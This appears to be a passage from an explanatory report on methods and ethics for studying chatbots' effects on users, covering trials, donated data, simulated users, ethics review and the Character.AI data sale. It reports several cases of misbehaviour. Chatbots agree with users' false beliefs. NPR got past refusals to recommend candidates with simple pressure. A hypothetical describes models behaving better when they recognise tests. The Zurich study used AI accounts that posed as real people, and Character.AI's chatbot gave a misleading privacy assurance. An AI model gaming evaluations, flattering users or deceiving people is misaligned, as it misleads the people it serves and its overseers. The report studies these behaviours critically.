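The difference in loneliness between people with and without an AI friend has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the AI friend + gap that would exist without it

Suppose people with AI friends average 2.6 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and everyone else averages 2.2. If the first group would have averaged 2.7 without their AI friends, the AI reduced their loneliness by 0.1, and the gap between the groups would have been 0.5 without it. If they would have averaged 2.2, the AI caused the whole 0.4 gap. Gallup could survey ten times as many people and measure the gap more precisely, but it still couldn't tell how the AI had changed it.

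If chance decides who gets the AI friend, the two groups start out the same on average. Lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group, and so are people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Chance still leaves some differences, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large they are likely to be. Without a trial, researchers can adjust only for the traits they have measured.

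### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes of interaction with three types of topic. The modes were text only, a neutral and professional voice, and a more expressive "engaging" voice. Participants talked about anything they liked, a daily personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how history shaped modern technology.

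Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). The table gives the estimated differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for starting scores, age and gender. The first three rows are also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
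|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these are statistically significant but small on scales of four or five points. The last row is also not a result of random assignment, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. People who saw less of others at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more, so the Gallup problem also arises within this trial.

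The adjustment for time makes the other rows less reliable too. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with the text version and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who uses the text version for ten minutes a day may therefore be keener, or lonelier, than someone who uses the engaging voice for as long. Comparing people who spent equal time with each version partly undoes the random assignment. It would be safer to compare everyone assigned to each version, however long they used it.

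Across all participants, loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did contact with other people. Nobody can attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Participants who started with high scores also tended to score lower at the end, which may be regression to the mean. An unusually high score is partly due to chance, so the next one is usually closer to average.

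The trial also lost most of its participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. They were spread fairly evenly across the conditions, with at least 99 in each, so no version seems to have driven away far more people than the others. But different kinds of people may have left each one. If the engaging voice upset some participants and they quit, the final questionnaires would make it look better than it was.

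Even participants who finished the trial averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so it provides almost no evidence about use as intense as the nearly four hours a day alleged in Adam Raine's case.

### The same question in three million conversations

Phang and colleagues paired the trial with an analysis of more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They used 25 classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". In a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

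The trial assigned people to voice or text at random and found no clear evidence that voice increased emotional cues. The text chatbot produced more of them than either voice did. Someone with only the conversation records might conclude that voice draws people into emotional conversations, but Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. This is the most likely explanation, though the trial was less natural than ordinary use because many participants had to discuss set topics and nearly 70 percent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

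The records were better for finding extreme users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode over three months. Most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Some users' conversations became more emotional over time and others' became less so. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives had caused these changes.

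### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment without help from the company that made the model. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, and altered its behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they multiplied by a setting called λ and added to the model's internal calculations. At λ = +1 the chatbot was warm and sought a relationship with the user, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally.

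The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. It also randomized whether they discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could use their earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A short A/B test like the one OpenAI relied on before its GPT-4o update would therefore have exaggerated the lasting appeal of warmth. Users of the warmer versions also showed more attachment. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a gap that widened over the month, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate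 setting, around λ = 0.5.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely. But a few people could be seriously harmed without the average changing much. If one participant in a hundred got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania, a trial of this size would include only one or two affected people.

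Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as those who had a single conversation. This comparison is weaker than the one between warm and cold versions, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, included the low-AI comparison that the ChatGPT trial lacked. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group (estimated difference −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person. Most participants used AI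 mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help instead.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't hide from participants which group they were in, so some people may have felt better because they expected to. Their result is also about giving up AI altogether, and may have nothing to do with warmth or flattery. Someone who asks a colleague instead of ChatGPT about a spreadsheet gets some company, however warm or flattering ChatGPT is.

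### Donated conversations beside a four-week study

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (June 2026) used two sources to study how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. The first was 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI. The researchers kept 145 of these after removing conversations that were too short and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. The second was a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions.

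The donated half of the data shows how two commercial products responded to people who had chosen to use them, which the researchers could not have recreated. When users expressed distress, Replika mostly asked questions and offered warmth. The four-week half shows change over time under known conditions. GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. When the distress had an internal source, such as self-doubt, it became more likely to set boundaries or refer users elsewhere, and less likely to push back.

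The researchers don't attribute differences between the three chatbots to the products alone, because the two halves of the data differ in their users and in how the conversations were collected. The 110 people also all used the same chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show whether GPT-4.1 changed because of its memory or because people told it different things once they knew it better.

One part of the study comes close to the example claim. The researchers estimated how likely each of the three chatbots was to agree when a user expressed a significant belief, true or false, and found no clear difference between them. But their labelling model often missed disagreement, identifying only about a third of the replies that the researchers themselves had labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral.

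### Three experiments and who can run them

Only experiments that randomly assign people can show how a chatbot affects its users. Two cheaper kinds of experiment show how the chatbot itself behaves. In one, another model or a person following a script plays the user. In the other, the researcher replays real conversations to several models.

| Experiment | What the researcher controls | What an outsider can do | What it misses |
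|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of people | Which chatbot, setting or task each person gets | Use an open model or the API, ask people to change their own settings, or ask them to stop using AI | Hidden features and unreleased versions of commercial products |
| Simulated users | Everything the "user" writes | Run it through the API or, more slowly, through the product | Effects on people, and how real users would have reacted |
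| Replay of real prompts | The whole conversation before the reply | Run it through the API with public or donated transcripts | Everything after the next reply |

Fang and colleagues needed OpenAI to provide specially configured accounts. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using an open model, but it was much smaller than the leading chatbots. To relate their trial to chatbots on the market, they also gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 models. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, and scores rose by about a point a year between 2023 and 2025. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28, fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

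### Whether simulated users behave like people

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on two tests done before the US midterms, a story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In NPR's own test, reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider.

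OpenAI objected that NPR's test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how common such responses are, but NPR still showed that the refusals were easy to get around. Conversation records can show how often people ask for voting advice. Anthropic found that about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations contained a request for whom or what to vote for. The share of conversations that end in a list of candidates is the share in which people ask for one, multiplied by the chance that the chatbot provides it. Outsiders can estimate that chance with an experiment, but only the company can measure how often people ask across all its users.

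Simulated users can also distort the second number. If a chatbot agrees with 30 percent of the false statements users insist on but only 10 percent overall, as in the earlier example, a simulated user told never to back down would make it look three times as agreeable as it is. Suh and Chang's simulated users likewise produced very different results from the same model.

Testers can check whether simulated users behave like real ones by starting conversations with both from the same first message, using the same version of the chatbot. They can then compare how often the user insists, changes the subject or leaves. If simulated users insist too often, testers can give less weight to the conversations in which they do. A comparison between two versions may still be valid when simulated users are unrealistic, provided that the versions don't differ mainly in how they handle something real users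 do and simulated ones don't.

Models' recognition of tests is a worse problem when comparing versions. Suppose two versions both agree with 10 percent of real users' false beliefs, but never agree when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 40 percent of simulated conversations as tests, it will score 6 percent. If the new one recognises 70 percent, it will score 3 percent, and its maker could claim to have halved the problem. More realistic simulated users would reduce this error. A company could also measure the error directly by comparing each version's test results with records of similar conversations with real users.

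Replay avoids some of the artificiality because real people wrote the messages. It can also test the effect of length, which simple comparisons of long and short conversations can't isolate. A researcher could take a false statement from message 80 of a donated conversation and send it to a model either with the full history or with only the few messages needed to make sense of it. If the model agrees more often with the full history, the earlier messages caused the difference, since the user and the statement are the same.

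The earlier messages may matter because there are so many of them or because the chatbot has already agreed with the user. Removing only the earlier agreement would help separate these explanations. The test is also fairer to the version that took part in the original conversation than to a new version, which might never have said what the transcript attributes to it.

### The dispute over the election test

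Outsiders usually run large tests through the API, so companies can reply that the API isn't the product. This happened with the other test in NPR's story, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The consultancy put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

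Anthropic's spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. Proof News had earlier reported that Anthropic and Meta did not carry their chatbots' election safeguards over to their APIs, and that the same Claude model answered differently in the chatbot and through the API. Web access also matters a great deal, because a model without it would have to rely on its training data, and registration deadlines change. In its own tests of midterm questions, Anthropic found that two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so these figures don't show that Claude's error rate was low.

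The nonprofit's reply addresses the right question, but how much it settles depends on how many answers were compared. With 200 answers from each route and an error rate of about one in three, chance alone could produce a difference of 9 percentage points, so a test of that size could find "comparable" results even if there were a real gap. The gap could also go the other way, as it did on average in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

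Both sides could settle this without much work. The nonprofit could ask the same questions through both routes on the same day, with web search on, and publish every pair of answers. Anthropic could say which safeguards the API had lacked and which wrong answers those safeguards would have changed. Until then, the answers collected on the web are the better evidence about what voters see.

### A trial inside the product

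Only the company can randomly change hidden features for people using the real product. It can give two groups different versions, memory systems or safety filters while keeping everything else the same, and include enough people to study uncommon situations. Companies already do this in A/B tests, usually to learn what people like. Phang and colleagues argue that users should knowingly opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Such a trial would also need approval from an ethics board.

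For the example claim, the company could invite a random sample of adult users to take part. The experiment would begin when a participant first stated a false belief after message 40 of a conversation. The company would randomly assign either the old or the new version to reply, and would randomly give that version either the full history or a short, neutral summary. The participant would keep the same assignment for the rest of the conversation and for any other long conversation in the next four weeks.

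In this design, the company assigns versions at random only after the user makes the false statement, so the version can't affect who reaches that point. If the company assigned versions at the start of a conversation, a more agreeable version might keep more people talking until message 40, and the two groups would no longer be alike. A classifier would have to spot false beliefs as people typed them, and it would make mistakes. Reviewers could later remove the statements it wrongly flagged without biasing the comparison, as long as they read only the user's statement and didn't know which group the person was in.

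The main result would be how often the chatbot agreed in its first reply. It might look like this:

| Version | Full history | Short summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| New | 14% | 7% | 7 points |

In this invented result, a long history increases agreement in both versions, but more in the new one. That would support both halves of the example claim. If the rates in the two columns were about the same, the history wouldn't be the cause, and capping conversation length probably wouldn't help.

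If each person made one statement and every statement were labelled correctly, the company would need about 720 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the old version's 4-point difference. To detect that the new version's difference is 3 points larger, it would need about 2,900 per group, or 11,600 in total. If only one participant in twenty stated a false belief late in a long conversation during the trial, the company would need to enrol about 232,000 people. Few universities could recruit that many, but they would be a small fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

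The company could get the first replies more cheaply by privately replaying the same conversations with all four arrangements, but it needs the live trial to find out what happens to people afterwards. Researchers could count how often participants returned to the false belief, and ask them four weeks later how sure they were of it and whether they had acted on it. They should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who stopped using the chatbot. They should also try to reach the people who stopped, because someone who quits after an argument with the chatbot may still hold the belief.

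## Consent and ethics review

The trial proposed for the example claim would give some people a version of a chatbot that the researchers suspect agrees with false beliefs more often. A university would normally need an ethics board's approval to run the trial, but an AI company in the United States that paid for it itself often wouldn't.

### What a board asks

In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards, and the main federal rules for them are the Common Rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a board must have at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns aren't scientific. Members can't review projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

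The board has to find that the risks are as small as a sound design allows and reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks that the researchers will choose participants fairly, protect their privacy, and provide extra safeguards for children and other vulnerable people. But it isn't supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the results. A board could therefore approve a harmless study of what keeps people talking to a chatbot, even if a company might use the findings to make its product harder to stop using.

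Participants usually have to give informed consent. Researchers must tell them the purpose of the study, how long it lasts, what will happen, what could go wrong and how confidential the records will be. People must be free to refuse or to leave without penalty, and researchers can't use the consent form to make them give up legal rights. A review board can waive consent if the research carries minimal risk, wouldn't harm people's rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. Minimal risk means no more risk than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The waiver matters for studies of existing records, because it would be hard to get consent from a million users.

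### How the rules treat different kinds of data

| What the researcher uses | Usual treatment under the Common Rule |
|---|---|
| Public conversations, such as WildChat | Usually exempt, with no new consent |
| Private records without identifiers | Often exempt, if the researcher doesn't contact or re-identify anyone |
| Donated histories | Consent from donors, and usually some form of board review |
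| Live experiments on users | Board review and consent, unless the experiment is brief and harmless and adults agree to it in advance |

Some publicly accessible data was never meant to be public. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, note that in August 2025 Google was found to be listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared inadvertently, some with passport numbers or medical records. A researcher who collected those pages could probably have claimed the exemption for public information. But the exemption only determines whether federal rules require review, so researchers still have to decide whether using such pages is right.

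The exemption for records without identifiers depends on whether the researcher could "readily" work out who someone is. This standard is looser than the one in the draft European guidance, and what counts as "readily" changes with technology. Li traced some of Anthropic's interviewees for less than 50 cents an attempt, which suggests they were fairly easy to identify. The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with help from experts in re-identification.

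A researcher who receives only totals may not be studying "human subjects", because the definition requires contact with people or identifiable private information about them. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot could probably have made this argument.

### Research that companies pay for themselves

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a company that tests its own chatbot with its own money. The rule also defines research as work that aims to produce generalisable knowledge, so a company can describe an A/B test as product development even when the test changes what thousands of people read.

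State law can go further, as in Maryland, which requires research on people to follow the federal rules whoever pays for it. Universities usually review privately funded studies too, though not always by the same criteria. According to its *DHHS Regulations*, the University of Nevada, Reno may adapt the federal criteria for minimal-risk research that no federal agency funds or regulates.

Companies can instead set up an internal review panel, pay a commercial board, or work with a university whose board reviews the project, as OpenAI did for its four-week trial with MIT. Anthropic's pilot relied on contracts, staff review of the results and an outside privacy audit. A privacy audit can establish whether a study is likely to expose someone, but not whether the study should happen or whether the users would object. An internal panel can consider those questions, but no federal rule requires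 it to include an outsider or exclude employees with a stake in the product.

### What European law requires

The GDPR applies to both companies and universities, and who funds the work makes little difference. Anyone using personal data needs a legal basis. Data donation projects usually rely on consent. A public university may be able to rely on its public task, and a company often relies on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of its users.

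People reveal their health, religion, politics and sex lives in conversations with AI. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless a further exception applies, and legitimate interests alone are not enough. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and proper safeguards, such as removing identifiers where the research allows it. National laws differ, so a study that is lawful in one country may need a different justification in another.

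A donor's consent doesn't cover the other people in the conversation. If a man asks ChatGPT how to cope with his mother's dementia and later donates the chat, he has donated her medical information too. Researchers would need another basis for using it, most plausibly the research exception. The GDPR doesn't require them to contact her if that would take disproportionate effort, but they still have to protect her interests. They can remove her name, forbid staff to look her up, and avoid quoting the passage.

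American rules could also cover the mother if she is identifiable, because they define a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information. Neither these rules nor the GDPR covers the dead, so neither would treat Adam Raine as a research subject, although both could protect the relatives and friends he wrote about.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and some saw fewer negative ones, while comparison groups had posts left out of their feeds at random. Software counted the emotional words in the posts these people wrote.

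People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the reverse effect. These effects were tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood, but the experiment showed that changing the feed changed what people wrote.

No university board had approved the manipulation. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, concluded that its board didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had access only to the results. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Journalists then found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until Facebook added the word four months after the experiment.

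Critics objected that users had not known about Facebook's experiment or had a chance to opt out, and that the company had tried to make some people's feeds gloomier without checking whether they were depressed. Kramer replied that the company had wanted to know whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out, and that the effect on anyone was very small. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer offered a stronger defence, arguing that Facebook was already free to choose any feed for everyone without knowing its effects, so it would be perverse to object only when the company tried to find out. She also thought an ethics board could properly have approved such a study.

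Meyer makes a good argument against banning experiments on products, but it doesn't show that secrecy was necessary. Facebook could have recruited volunteers for a study of news feeds without telling them which posts it would hide, or at least told people afterwards. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but didn't retract the paper. It also noted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Later in 2014, Facebook announced an internal review process for sensitive research.

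### Zurich's undisclosed comments on Reddit

In the second case, a university ethics committee had raised concerns. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as ordinary users. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

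Some comments were generic and others were personalised. For the personalised ones, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers counted how often posters awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a reply that changed their view. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

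The committee had considered the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called this part of the work exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and obey the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody beforehand, and the forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on people's values, which the committee had considered, to personalised ones without going back to the committee. In their instructions to the model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had consented.

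The researchers answered that people who knew about the AI would have behaved differently, that someone had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. The first point is true of many experiments. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the same forum, without sending AI replies to the people who wrote them. That method can only partly replace a live experiment, because it can't show whether a reply changes the mind of someone who holds the view. Researchers could come closer to testing that by recruiting people who agree in advance that some of their discussion partners may be AI and that they won't be told which until the end.

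The Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless experiments covers studies that involve deception only if participants have agreed beforehand that the researchers may mislead them.

After the moderators made the experiment on their forum's users public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its committee would review such studies more strictly. It initially argued that the risks had been minimal and the findings were important, but the researchers decided not to publish.

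### What donors agreed to

Donation studies can get consent in a more ordinary way, because the researchers have to approach each person for the data anyway.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the InVivoGPT researchers got approval from their institution's ethics board, explained the risks of donating data, and asked for explicit consent. They paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey, $3 for other files, and $1 each for lists of shared chats and rated replies. The conversations were the only compulsory part of the donation. The researchers didn't collect the file containing names and email addresses, and they promised not to share the data with third parties.

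The researchers' use of GPT-4o to label the conversations complicates that promise. They note that participants had originally confided in a model from the same family. Donors may well be content to have OpenAI's software process their chats a second time, but this is worth explaining on the consent form.

Zaman and Garimella also had a review board's approval. They explained the aims of the research, obtained explicit consent and paid above the local minimum wage. A group of 212 Indian participants also gave them Google and YouTube histories and answered questions about religion, caste, income and voting. The researchers left caste out of their tests of what a model could infer, because showing how to infer it might have encouraged others to profile people by caste. The participants' consent wouldn't have removed that risk, which fell mostly on people outside the study.

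A consultancy got the histories for *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* from paid volunteers through a commercial data provider. The paper's ethics section describes several protections, such as removing direct identifiers and restricting access, but doesn't name a review board. Readers therefore have only the team's own judgement that the protections were enough, though that doesn't make the study unethical.

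Even careful consent is limited because few people remember what they typed two years ago. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5 percent of messages. A donation site could let people search their history and remove conversations before uploading it. Their consent would be better informed, but the sample would be worse because people would probably remove the embarrassing conversations that researchers most need. Researchers should at least record how many conversations each donor removed.

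### Whether accepting the terms is consent

Most people whose conversations a company analyses have only accepted its terms. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. On at least two services, clicking thumbs up or down could override a user's choice to keep that conversation out of training, though people who rate a reply probably don't intend to consent to that.

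Accepting a chatbot's terms of service may give the company legal permission for some uses of the data, but it is not informed consent to a study. The user doesn't learn the study's purpose or risks, and can't refuse to take part while continuing to use the chatbot. The Common Rule allows "broad consent" to research that hasn't been planned yet, but people must still be told what types of research might happen, how long the data may be kept, and that they might not have agreed to some of the studies.

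Companies don't necessarily need individual consent for every table they publish. Asking for it would leave out people who refuse or ignore the message, which would bias estimates of prevalence. A review board might reasonably waive consent for a count that exposes nobody. An experiment that makes a chatbot warmer towards lonely people is different, because it changes how participants are treated and could hurt them.

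Users' views give companies some reason to be careful. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant then read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The scenarios varied at random in who received the data, why, and with what protections.

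| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness |
|---|---|
| User not told about the collection, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 points |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 points |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 points |
| User informed, but not asked | −0.4 points, no clear difference |
| University social scientist instead of a hospital | +0.3 points, no clear difference |
| Big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 points, no clear difference |

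People showed no clear preference for academics over companies. The purpose made no clear difference either, and studying the risks of AI scored no better than personalising advertisements. Tran and colleagues emphasise informed consent, but the estimates suggest that people mostly minded not being told. The scenarios specified that the user had been asked for consent but not whether they had agreed, which may explain why asking scored no better than informing.

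With a hospital as the recipient and every safeguard in place, the estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral point of 50. Without the safeguards it was about 34. These were hypothetical cases, and the sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the country does. People might be more generous towards a real study that was properly explained to them, as the thousands who have donated their histories suggest.

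### Minors

Teenagers are among the users people worry about most, and they are the hardest to study. A separate part of the federal rules protects children, and it generally requires a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. It was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 45*. The exemption for brief, harmless experiments applies only to adults, but researchers studying children can still use the exemptions for public records and records without identifiers.

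Requiring parental permission protects children, but it also removes some of the most important cases from the sample. A teenager who tells a chatbot what he can't tell his parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form. Ethics boards can sometimes waive permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, for instance in research on abuse. They would need a good substitute, such as an independent adult who can help the teenager decide whether to take part.

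Researchers could also invite 18- and 19-year-olds to donate the conversations they had at 15 or 16. These donors can consent for themselves, and the research requires no experiments on children. The conversations would be a few years old, and the sample would exclude anyone who had deleted theirs or had died, so this method would supplement research with current teenagers, not replace it.

### Users in crisis

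A researcher who reads donated chats may find a plan for suicide. If the conversation is a year old, it is usually too late to intervene in that crisis, though the person may still be at risk. If the records have no identifiers, the researcher can't reach the person. One condition of the exemption from full review for such records is also that researchers don't contact the people in them, so a study that relies on the exemption can't offer them help.

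Researchers who collect chats from a standing panel every week should expect some to show possible suicidal planning or intent. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate, a panel of 1,000 typical users would include one or two such people a week. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other members would add about ten false alarms a week. Calling everyone it flagged would frighten people who had only been writing, say, a crime novel, and some would leave the panel, but ignoring every flag would be much worse.

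A clinician should read the flagged passages quickly, and someone outside the research team should hold the contact details. Before they join, participants should know how soon someone will read their chats, when they might get a call, and whether the caller might contact the emergency services. Some will write less freely as a result. If the researchers can't offer timely checks, they should say so, because participants might otherwise assume that someone is watching over them.

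A live trial also needs a stopping rule. If one version of a chatbot starts doing clearly worse with people in distress, the researchers should stop assigning people to it, even if that leaves them with a wider confidence interval.

### Leaving after the data have been shared

Participants can stop at any time, but under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of their data unlawful. Averages already published will still include their data, and if the researchers have released the transcripts, other people will have copies.

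Removing identifiers makes it harder to honour withdrawals, because researchers can't delete a donor's history without knowing which one it is. They could keep a key linking donors to records, but someone could steal it. If they destroy the key, they can no longer honour withdrawals. A reasonable compromise is to give each donor a random code at the time of donation. The researchers needn't keep a list of who has which code, and anyone who quotes theirs can have the history deleted. Some donors will lose their codes, so the consent form should also give a date on which the team will delete everything.

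### When the company that holds the conversations is sold

People who agree to share their conversations with a company are also relying on it to stay in business. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users' conversations were among the assets for sale.

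Character.AI's users could hardly have foreseen from what they were told that their chats might be sold. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, describes a filing in which the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it answered, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

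Character.AI's sale of user chats covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included details such as IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was incorporated the day before Character.AI selected it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the bidder's $10 million offer depended on a court order to transfer the chats without further consent. Hong (2026) found in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use the data.

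Forty-two attorneys general objected. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denies that it is selling to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will run the service and users will keep their chat histories. It also says that under-18s' accounts and data won't be transferred. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

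Excluding minors' accounts answers only part of the objection. The attorneys general also want to protect chats that people wrote as minors, and someone who confided in a character at 16 may be 19 now. Some minors will also have given a false age when they signed up.

The same thing could happen to a research collection held by a start-up or a commercial data provider. Donors should know who may take over their conversations if the holder closes or changes owner, and the agreement should require the holder to delete them unless the new owner accepts the same limits. InVivoGPT's deletion deadline limits how long its conversations could be sold.

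## Whether research is independent when the company controls access

Ethics rules cover how researchers treat people, but not who gets to do the research. When a company holds the conversations, it usually decides who can study them, and it can influence what the public learns without changing anyone's paper.

### Influence without editing

A company that controls access can skew the published findings by choosing which researchers to work with, even if every paper is honest. Suppose 20 groups ask to study a chatbot, and half of the studies would turn out badly for its maker. The company can't know the results in advance, but it can make a fair guess from the topics. If it accepts eight of the ten favourable studies and four of the ten unfavourable ones, a third of the published studies will be unfavourable instead of half.

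A company that controls access can decide which research questions to approve. A study of how people divide work with a chatbot is less likely to embarrass the company than a study of how often the chatbot endorses delusions.

A company that controls access can draw the sample itself, and the dates it chooses can exclude the behaviour being studied. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was in use for only a few days in April 2025, so a sample from May would have contained none of that version's replies.

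The company can also remove results before the researchers see them, or end access. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used for years to see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers may censor themselves for fear of losing access.

### How Anthropic's pilot measures up

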